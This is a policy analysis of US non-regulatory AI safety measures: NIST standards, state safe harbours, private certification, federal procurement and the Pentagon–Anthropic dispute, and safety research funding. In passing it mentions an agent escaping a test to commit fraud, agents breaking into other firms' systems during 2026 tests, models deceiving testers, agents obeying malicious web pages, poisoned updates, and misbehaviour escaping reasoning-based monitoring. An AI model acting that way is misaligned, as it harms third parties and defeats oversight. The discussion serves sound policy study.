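Supporters of voluntary AI standards often cite the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. President Obama ordered it in February 2013, and NIST published it a year later. It originally sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and a 2024 revision added a sixth, govern. Each function breaks down into specific outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of devices. A company compares its current practices with the ones it wants and plans the changes it needs to make.

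The framework spread well beyond its first audience of power companies, banks and other critical infrastructure. In May 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use it, and Italy, Israel and Uruguay drew on it for their own national frameworks. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 percent of US organisations used it in 2015 and forecast 50 percent by 2020. A 2016 survey of 338 security and technology professionals, sponsored by the security company Tenable, put use at 29 percent. Neither figure measures how much of the framework those organisations applied.

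In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that for only three of 16 critical sectors had the responsible agencies determined how widely organisations had adopted the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. NIST had published the framework eight years earlier.

Evidence on security outcomes is thinner still. The same audit reported a 32 percent increase in the use of recommended controls among 146 water utilities that had asked for and received technical assessments. That figure measures precautions rather than break-ins, and utilities that ask for help may be unusually keen to improve. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared its clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were almost six times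 less likely to have had a cyber incident. This supports one of the framework's precautions, though careful companies probably differ from careless ones in other ways too.

Requiring federal agencies to use the framework did not quickly fix their cybersecurity either. In 2018, a year after Trump's order, OMB rated the cybersecurity programmes of 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk". No study appears to have isolated the framework's effect on the number or cost of breaches.

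The precedent is therefore evidence that a voluntary federal document can become a common reference within a few years, but much weaker evidence that such a document improves safety. For AI standards in general, NIST has only begun to sketch how to judge whether a standard achieves its goals.

### How state laws give standards legal force

Ohio and Connecticut give legal protection to companies that follow certain voluntary security standards, but don't require companies to adopt them. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain negligence claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, including NIST's. A 2021 Connecticut law protects such companies from punitive damages.

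Some states have used the same method for AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bans several intentional abuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or crime. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first enacted, offered similar protection in discrimination cases to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators postponed the act before its original start date.

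Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's guidance, so NIST can change what a defence under that law requires without a vote in Texas. This keeps the law current, but it also gives a White House that edits the guidance some influence over who wins a state lawsuit.

California's SB 53 comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer that promised in detail to follow the misuse-risk guidelines could face a penalty for ignoring them, but it could instead describe its approach in general terms, which would leave little to enforce.

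### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a larger reward. Under his *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a legislature would create a commission to license several private certifiers. Each certifier would write its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. A developer could choose a certifier or stay out.

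A certified developer would gain protection from tort suits (private claims for injury or loss) over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer for failing to prevent it. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by an agent that escaped from a test.

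Ball argues that juries with no expertise would otherwise set the first AI safety standards one lawsuit at a time, and that a single regulator would adapt too slowly. Competing certifiers could try different methods, including audits by AI systems. He would certify companies rather than individual models, because developers update models constantly and use some only internally. Audits would then cover internal use, which most proposals built around a model's release leave out.

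The main objection is that certifiers may compete on leniency. Suppose legal protection is worth $100 million a year to a developer, and a strict certifier's programme costs it $30 million while a lenient one's costs $10 million. The lenient programme saves $20 million, so a developer considering only money will choose it unless it raises the chance of losing a year's protection by more than 20 percentage points.

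Credit rating agencies faced a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, since the banks that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

Ball anticipates the problem. If a certifier negligently ignored a client's failures, the commission could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose protection. Careful developers would have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But there are only about a dozen important frontier developers. If five of them shared a certifier, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate. The threat would also be much weaker if companies kept their protection for harm that occurred before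 the revocation.

An experiment in India suggests a better safeguard. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. A commission could assign certifiers to AI developers in the same way, although that would remove much of the competition that Ball wants.

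His plan would also weaken the pressure that lawsuits over misuse put on certified developers, so the certifier would have to be a better safeguard than the courts it replaced. One of his variants limits this danger by ending full protection above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. That variant looks clearly preferable for catastrophic risk.

Neither Congress nor the administration has set up such a system. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Without a statute, that organisation could not offer its members the legal protection that Ball's plan relies on.

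### Is there enough settled practice to write down?

Most successful safety standards record what engineers already know how to do. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, ten years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Engineers could calculate the pressure at which a boiler would burst, and the code limited the working pressure of new boilers to about a fifth of that. States and cities then made the code compulsory. Nobody can calculate the capability at which an AI model becomes catastrophic, so developers cannot keep a model a known margin below it.

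In its misuse-risk guidelines, NIST called the available approaches "still nascent" and acknowledged that best practices for measuring capabilities and monitoring misuse "remain in flux". Its later draft on benchmark testing was open for comment until March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that practices for making evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

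The gap is smaller for protecting model weights, which is largely ordinary computer security, a field with decades of practice. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable governments. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that the AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* will extend the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Companies scored worst on weight security among their 2023 promises, so a precise standard could help soon.

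Incident reporting is less mature but still manageable. After a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 people, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed unfinished work, including evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between model developers and users. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that September, called for common measurements and reporting protocols. Developers could agree on a reporting form and a deadline without first solving any scientific problem.

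No comparable basis exists for deciding how much evidence is enough to show that a model will not help cause a pandemic or act against its developer's intentions. A standard written too early could make matters worse. If a 2024 standard had specified reading a model's written reasoning as the way to catch misbehaviour, a company could have met it in late 2026 and still missed much of the misbehaviour, because models could by then solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. If a state had also given companies that met the standard a legal defence, they would have had less reason to look for a better method.

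A binding rule would be limited by the same lack of knowledge, because an agency cannot require a reliable test that nobody has invented. Voluntary guidance should at least be easier to update, since NIST can revise it without a rulemaking. But the misuse-risk guidelines have stayed in draft for almost two years even though they don't need a rulemaking, so political priorities can delay a voluntary standard as much as legal process delays a rule.

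A rule could, however, force companies to produce the evidence that good standards require. Pollution researchers had such evidence because the law made companies report their toxic releases. Frontier developers can keep their failed safety tests and near misses private, and a standards committee can only ask for them.

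## What can federal purchasing require of AI developers?

A federal agency can refuse to buy from an AI developer that withholds evidence about its models, which gives it leverage that a standards committee lacks. The agency can write conditions into the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. It might require safety test results, access for its own testers, or a security audit. A company that dislikes the conditions can sell to other customers instead. The winning company accepts the conditions by signing the contract, and if it breaks them, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract.

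### What agencies ask for now

Most current policy comes from three OMB memoranda. M-25-21, from April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. It applies mainly to the government rather than the private sector, according to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, human life or critical infrastructure. The National Law Review reports that agencies must ensure human oversight of these systems, offer remedies or appeals to the people affected, and stop using any system that does not comply. Agencies can waive these practices if they publicly justify the waiver.

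*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), issued the same day by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), covers purchasing. Vought told agencies to test products before choosing one, as far as practicable. Contracts must let the agency keep checking the system after purchase, using data the vendor cannot see, and the vendor must provide the access and time for this. Contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Vought encouraged agencies to require that each new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it.

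Agencies could use these rights for serious safety testing, but they have little reason to. An office that buys a chatbot to answer pension questions will check whether its answers are correct, not whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent. The memorandum also excludes national security systems, the intelligence agencies and ordinary commercial software with some AI built in.

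Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, December 2025), carries out the order. Under the memorandum, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. These cards often summarise how the developer trained the model, the risks it found and the model's test scores. An agency can also ask about content filters, bias tests and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

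The cards are the closest thing in the three memoranda to a safety disclosure. A footnote lets agencies use the documents more broadly when they compare bids, so an agency could favour a developer that had tested thoroughly for biological risks. But developers write their own cards, and the leading developers mostly publish theirs anyway. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency that buys through a reseller may get only what the developer is willing to share.

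On March 6, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, published the first draft of a proposed standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have overridden a seller's own commercial terms, as the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *AI for Government* (2026). GSA planned to add the clause in a routine update of its contracts and gave companies only two weeks to comment. It then postponed the clause and extended the comment deadline to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

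GSA published a revised clause on June 17 and retitled it to refer to safeguarding data within large language models, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The revision dropped the government's licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It also protected trade secrets and gave contractors a chance to fix a violation before GSA ended a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

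The revised clause would still reach developers that have no contract with the government, because each company in the supply chain would have to pass the requirements on to the next. It had been issued for comment and did not yet bind anyone. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) calls it a proposed rule, while BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes an advance notice that comes before formal rulemaking.

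AI that agencies use through the cloud normally also needs a security authorisation from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one security review instead of each doing its own. Traditionally, a provider puts in place controls from a NIST catalogue, such as encryption and limits on staff access, and an independent assessor tests them. The "High" level requires about 410 controls.

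FedRAMP protects government data and, to some extent, the copy of the model that runs in the authorised service. A developer's research computers, which hold its newest model before release, are usually outside that service. FedRAMP also doesn't test how much a model could help a criminal.

| Instrument | What a developer or vendor must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Let the agency test and monitor the system it buys | Capabilities unrelated to the agency's work |
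| M-26-04 | Supply use policies and a model, system or data card | Independent checks of the developer's claims |
| GSA draft clause | Protect government data throughout the supply chain | Dangerous capabilities |
| FedRAMP | Secure the cloud service | Models that the developer has not yet released |

Agencies must fit these requirements into the government's ordinary purchasing rules. The Federation of American Scientists found that the layers of guidance can be hard to navigate, particularly when officials must decide at what stage to assess risks. Adding a catastrophic-risk test to every purchase would make that worse. It would be simpler for one expert body, such as CAISI, to test each frontier model once and share the result with every agency.

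### Conditions on a product and on a company

All four instruments mainly govern the product the government buys. An agency could buy a well-tested model from a developer that was training a much more dangerous one. Product conditions would also have done little about the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems during developers' own tests in 2026.

Federal purchasing conditions could apply to a developer's whole company. For example, the government might buy only from developers that report every serious incident, protect all their model weights to a set standard, and let CAISI test each frontier model before release, whether or not any agency plans to buy it.

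Congress has used federal purchasing before to restrict what contractors do outside their government work. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act generally bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, even if the company uses it only in work unrelated to the government. Companies may keep the equipment if they give up federal contracts.

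Product conditions sometimes spread to other customers without any company-wide requirement. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer may build one model for everyone. A test done for the government then also informs other buyers. Safeguards and terms of use are cheaper to vary by customer. Anthropic sells national security agencies a separate version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. There can be good reasons to loosen restrictions for an agency. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

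### How much is federal business worth?

Direct federal contracts are small relative to the largest developers' revenue. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling at around that time. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026, so a contract paying the maximum of $100 million a year would provide about 0.2 percent of that. Known contracts leave out classified work and many sales through resellers, but even ten times as much would be about 2 percent.

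These sums limit what the government can demand. A 30-day wait before a release might cost a developer $150 million, assuming, as earlier, $5 million in lost profit a day. A developer would rationally give up a $100 million contract to avoid the wait, but it would probably accept a $5 million security audit to keep it.

The contracts are worth somewhat more to developers than the revenue they bring in. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1, presumably because they expected future sales, influence or prestige.

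The government has far more leverage over AI developers through other companies than through its own contracts with them. It spent about $755 billion on contracts in fiscal year 2024, and its contractors include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which supply computing power to AI developers and sell their models. Anthropic told the California court that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut this estimate, though a company suing the government has reason to make its losses look large. A $3 billion loss, for example, would be 30 times the most that Anthropic's own defence contract could pay in a year.

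Developers also have leverage because few companies can build a leading model, so an agency that insists on strict terms may have to settle for a weaker model. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", three days before he moved to ban it.

### The Defense Department against Anthropic's safeguards

The Defense Department used its purchasing power to try to remove Anthropic's restrictions on how it could use Claude. Their agreement had always prohibited using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Department used the model.

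In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered it to put similar language in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

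The Department was reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier that could rule out lawful missions. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". Many people would also prefer that elected officials, not company executives, decide how the military fights. But the Department could have addressed both concerns by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

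On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred cloud companies with military contracts from selling computing power to Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, and the Department later ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

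The effects spread beyond the Department. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Yet on March 4 the Department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

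### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on August 27. The 2010 law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the law refers to covert acts, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. Lin left the Department free to choose another supplier.

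On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Department under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The decision lets the Department keep removing Claude and bar its use in Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

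The two courts also gave different weight to what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery. The evidence in California was that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the Department and cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government then shifted its argument from the risk of a sudden shutdown to the risk of a "poisoned" update. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that concern, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Department cannot use old versions forever.

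An update from any AI developer could be poisoned, and testers can miss hidden behaviour in a model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Requiring every vendor to document and secure its training process would therefore address the danger better than excluding one company.

The majority's reading could also affect safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Suppose a developer openly trains its next model to refuse to plan cyberattacks, and the Department considers such planning necessary. That change seems to fit the majority's definition because it denies the Department a function it wants. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as covering deceptive acts, not a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

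On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

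### What the vaccine mandate cases allow

The government has wide freedom to decide what it buys and from whom, but less freedom to use contracts to manage the rest of a company's business. Presidents usually base government-wide conditions on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which is meant to provide an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit let President Carter require contractors to follow wage and price standards because the standards were closely enough connected to lowering government costs.

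President Biden went further in September 2021 by requiring federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The administration argued that healthier workers would miss fewer days and so make contracts cheaper and more efficient. Companies with federal contracts employ about a fifth of the American workforce, so the condition affected millions of people who did no work for the government.

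Three federal appeals courts largely rejected the argument. In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that the 1949 act lets a president make the government's purchasing efficient, but not regulate contractors' workforces to make the contractors efficient. In *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the Fifth Circuit observed that the same logic would let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight, and it required clear authority from Congress for such a broad power. The Eleventh Circuit ruled similarly in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), though it limited the relief to the parties before it.

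The Ninth Circuit upheld the COVID-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but vacated its decision after Biden ended the mandate in May of that year. The Supreme Court never settled the question. Appeals courts later also split over a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2024, while the Tenth upheld it that year and the Fifth in 2025.

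These cases suggest that a condition is legally safest when it concerns the thing the government is buying. An agency can easily explain why it wants to test a model that will handle tax records, or why the company hosting the model must report security breaches. A presidential order that made every contractor pause training above some level of capability would look much more like the vaccine mandate. The government would have to argue that the pause made its purchases cheaper or better, even though the pause was really meant to protect the public.

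Requirements to protect all model weights or report all serious incidents fall in between. The government could plausibly argue that it needs a trustworthy supplier, since a thief who steals an unreleased model may learn how to attack the version that agencies use. A statute like section 889 would remove most of the doubt about the president's authority, but it would still have to respect the Constitution, including the free-speech protections that Lin applied.

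### Purchasing conditions can need regulatory review

An agency can put a condition in a single contract without writing a rule. But a clause for all contracts usually goes into a procurement regulation, which may need a full analysis under Executive Order 12866. If a clause cost 500 contractors $200,000 each in a year, the total would reach the order's $100 million threshold for that analysis.

A separate statute generally requires the government to publish a purchasing policy for comment if it would impose significant costs on contractors. GSA called its March draft a "deviation", a way to depart from the standard purchasing regulation, and Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* noted that GSA had skipped traditional notice-and-comment rulemaking. The longer consultation that followed delayed the clause but led GSA to remove some of the clause's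 most aggressive terms.

Analysts should count the cost of such clauses even though no developer has to accept them. Companies may pass the cost on to taxpayers through higher prices. Some may stop bidding, which would leave agencies with fewer models to choose from. The repeal and offset requirements of Executive Order 14192 may also apply.

### Where a purchase stops being voluntary

An ordinary purchasing condition is non-regulatory if a developer that refuses it loses only federal sales, whether the condition applies to the product or to the whole company. The "any lawful use" term was non-regulatory in this sense because Anthropic could reject it and the Department could then buy elsewhere.

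Hegseth's wider ban was closer to an economic sanction than to a purchasing decision because it would have controlled other companies' private dealings with Anthropic. Using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude would have been a binding order. An analyst assessing the non-regulatory option should therefore exclude both measures and the leverage they would provide.

Without that leverage, purchasing can realistically secure the cheaper safeguards, such as test access, fuller model cards, prompt incident reports and better security for hosted models, but not a long delay from a company that earns 0.2 percent of its revenue from the government. It also cannot impose requirements on developers that do not want federal customers, including the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open-weight models.

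Conditions based on OMB memoranda may also be short-lived. M-25-22 replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject after about six months, and a future administration could replace M-25-22 just as quickly.

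## What would public funding of safety research buy?

An agency can demand a safety test from a vendor only if someone has worked out how to run it. Nobody yet has a reliable test for the worst risks, and public funding would pay for the research needed to develop one. This funding costs developers almost nothing, but the research is slow and may fail.

### Why companies do too little safety research

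Suppose a method for catching models that deceive their testers would cost $20 million to develop and would be worth $8 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $40 million, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $12 million, and the other four would get the method free once it was published or an employee changed jobs. The developer could try to keep the method secret, but then the other four developers' models would be less safe than they could be.

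Economists have measured this gap for ordinary research. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used data on American companies to estimate that research returned about 55 percent to society and 21 percent to the company that paid for it. The gap is probably wider for AI safety, because preventing a catastrophe mostly benefits people outside the company. Even a developer with no competitors would therefore spend too little.

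The Trump administration accepts the general argument. Its July guidance on research budgets for fiscal year 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), says the government's advantage lies in work whose payoffs are "long-horizon, broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately".

Companies pay for some safety research and publish much of it. This research helps them recruit, reassures customers and may head off regulation. The case for public funding therefore rests on the research they leave undone, which is hard to identify.

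### Crowding out

Public money "crowds out" private money when it pays for work that a company would otherwise have funded. If a $30 million federal programme leads developers to cut their own safety research by $10 million, it adds only $20 million of research.

Public funding can also crowd out private research, because its recipients compete for the same people. Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much federal research money goes into higher salaries, because the number of qualified scientists grows slowly. He thought that estimates that ignore this could overstate the effect of the spending by 30 to 50 percent. The problem may be worse for frontier AI, where few people have the relevant skills. If a university hires a safety researcher away from Anthropic, the total amount of safety research stays about the same, although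 the researcher may then publish more freely.

Public research funding often crowds out private funding, but not always. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed decades of studies, about a third of which found that public research money replaced private money. Government research can also attract private spending by showing that an idea works.

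The risk differs a great deal between kinds of safety research:

- **Evaluation science**, the study of how to test models, has a strong claim to public money, for the same reasons as government testing.
- **Defences against misuse** that protect outsiders, such as tools for finding flaws in hospital software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, also have a strong claim. The developer of the AI model captures little of the benefit.
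- **Interpretability**, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is a mixed case. Companies use it to debug products, but they have less reason to fund basic work that may take a decade.
- **Security** is mixed too. A developer already wants to keep its model weights from competitors, but it has too little reason to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service, because the public would bear much of the harm from that theft.

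Companies would work on some safety problems without public funding because customers notice them. These include models that fail to follow instructions, factual errors, and paid agents that obey malicious web pages.

Kratsios and Vought tell agencies that want to expand later-stage development to justify why it "would not occur absent Federal support". The same test would be sensible for safety grants, even early-stage ones.

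### What the federal government spends

The clearest federal safety programme is already closed. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, invited proposals for $20 million in grants over two fiscal years. It expected to make about nine awards a year, each of up to $800,000 over three years or $1.5 million over four (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, so taxpayers probably paid less than the full amount. The $10.9 million announced in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* is about half of the planned total.

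The programme covered both general-purpose systems and AI used in settings such as hospitals, courts and finance. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which would rule out much of the work on jailbreaks and model theft.

AI Forge, a newer programme, is more directly about AI safety. The 2025 AI Action Plan told the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's agency for high-risk research, to launch it with CAISI and NSF. It covers interpretability, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and AI control (ways to keep a system within its operators' intentions). The plan also proposed "AI Hackathons", which Breaking Defense describes as open invitations to outside experts, and a research strategy focused on interpretability, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying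 Executive Orders*.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that its research challenges lack immediate commercial payoff, so industry leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". That may well be right, but eight frontier AI companies attended the January 2026 workshop that settled the challenges. Although these companies know best which problems they are neglecting, they would also benefit if taxpayers paid for research they had planned to do themselves.

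DARPA first asked universities about their interest in June 2026, more than ten months after the Action Plan. It expected to make "several" awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026). GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page from the company that runs the programme's website, gives a cap of $1.5 million per project for the first cycle. The page lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Eight projects at the cap would cost $12 million, plus computing.

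AI Forge is a national security programme, so it will not necessarily fund the research that would most protect the public. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle. They include enforcing limits on agents and controlling automated AI research, which matter well beyond the military. None of the challenge titles mentions biological weapons.

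Executive Order 14409 provided no new money. Section 2(e), as printed in the Federal Register, gave the OMB director until early July 2026 to determine whether existing grant programmes had funds for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". Such detection is a useful defence against cyberattacks but only a small part of safety research. The order did not require OMB to publish its determination.

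The larger federal totals are of little use for estimating safety funding. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the president's request for all AI research in fiscal year 2026 at $2.8 billion. The supplement sorts computing research into 12 categories but has none for safety. The AI category includes "AI security and resilience" along with datasets, basic methods and human-AI collaboration, while other relevant work falls under cybersecurity.

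| Programme | Amount | Period | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | Fiscal years 2023–24 | All, though not all for frontier AI |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | From 2026 | Most, for national security |
| CAISI | $11.0 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Testing and research combined |
| All NSF work on AI | Over $700 million a year | Current | Not separated |
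| All federal AI research | $2.8 billion requested | Fiscal year 2026 | Not separated |

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, at $10 million a year, would be about 0.4 percent of that $2.8 billion request. The federal share for safety is higher than this because general programmes also fund some safety work. The National Science Foundation does not separate safety work within its AI total of over $700 million a year.

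Labels can both overstate and understate how much funding goes to AI safety. The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests in safeguarding open-source ecosystems* describes grants of up to $1.5 million to each of eight teams working on weaknesses in open-source software. Those grants could reduce the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack, but few people would count them as AI safety spending.

Budget plans mostly favour work other than safety research. Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to treat the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, as a central research priority, but set no priority for AI safety. Kratsios told Congress in January that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science while overall federal research funding fell in 2027 (Scientific American, 2026).

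*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows one exception, a request to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The administration also asked for about $4.0 billion for NSF. The year before, it had asked for $3.9 billion and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. These requests are therefore a poor guide to what agencies will receive.

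### British and private spending

Britain moved faster, making its first grants before DARPA had asked American universities whether they were interested. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that this came a week after the White House had called for similar funding. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) and had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

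The average project received about £450,000. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also gave support. Their involvement suggests that a public fund can attract private money, though some of it might have gone to safety research anyway.

The British government planned a second round of its fund for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. Universities find it hard to build research groups on single rounds of funding because doctoral students need several years of support.

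Philanthropic spending is easier to trace than company spending. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published in 2023 and later updated, put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending at about $46 million in 2023. In early 2025 the foundation said it expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research through a single call for proposals. One foundation has therefore spent several times as much in a year as NSF's dedicated programme did.

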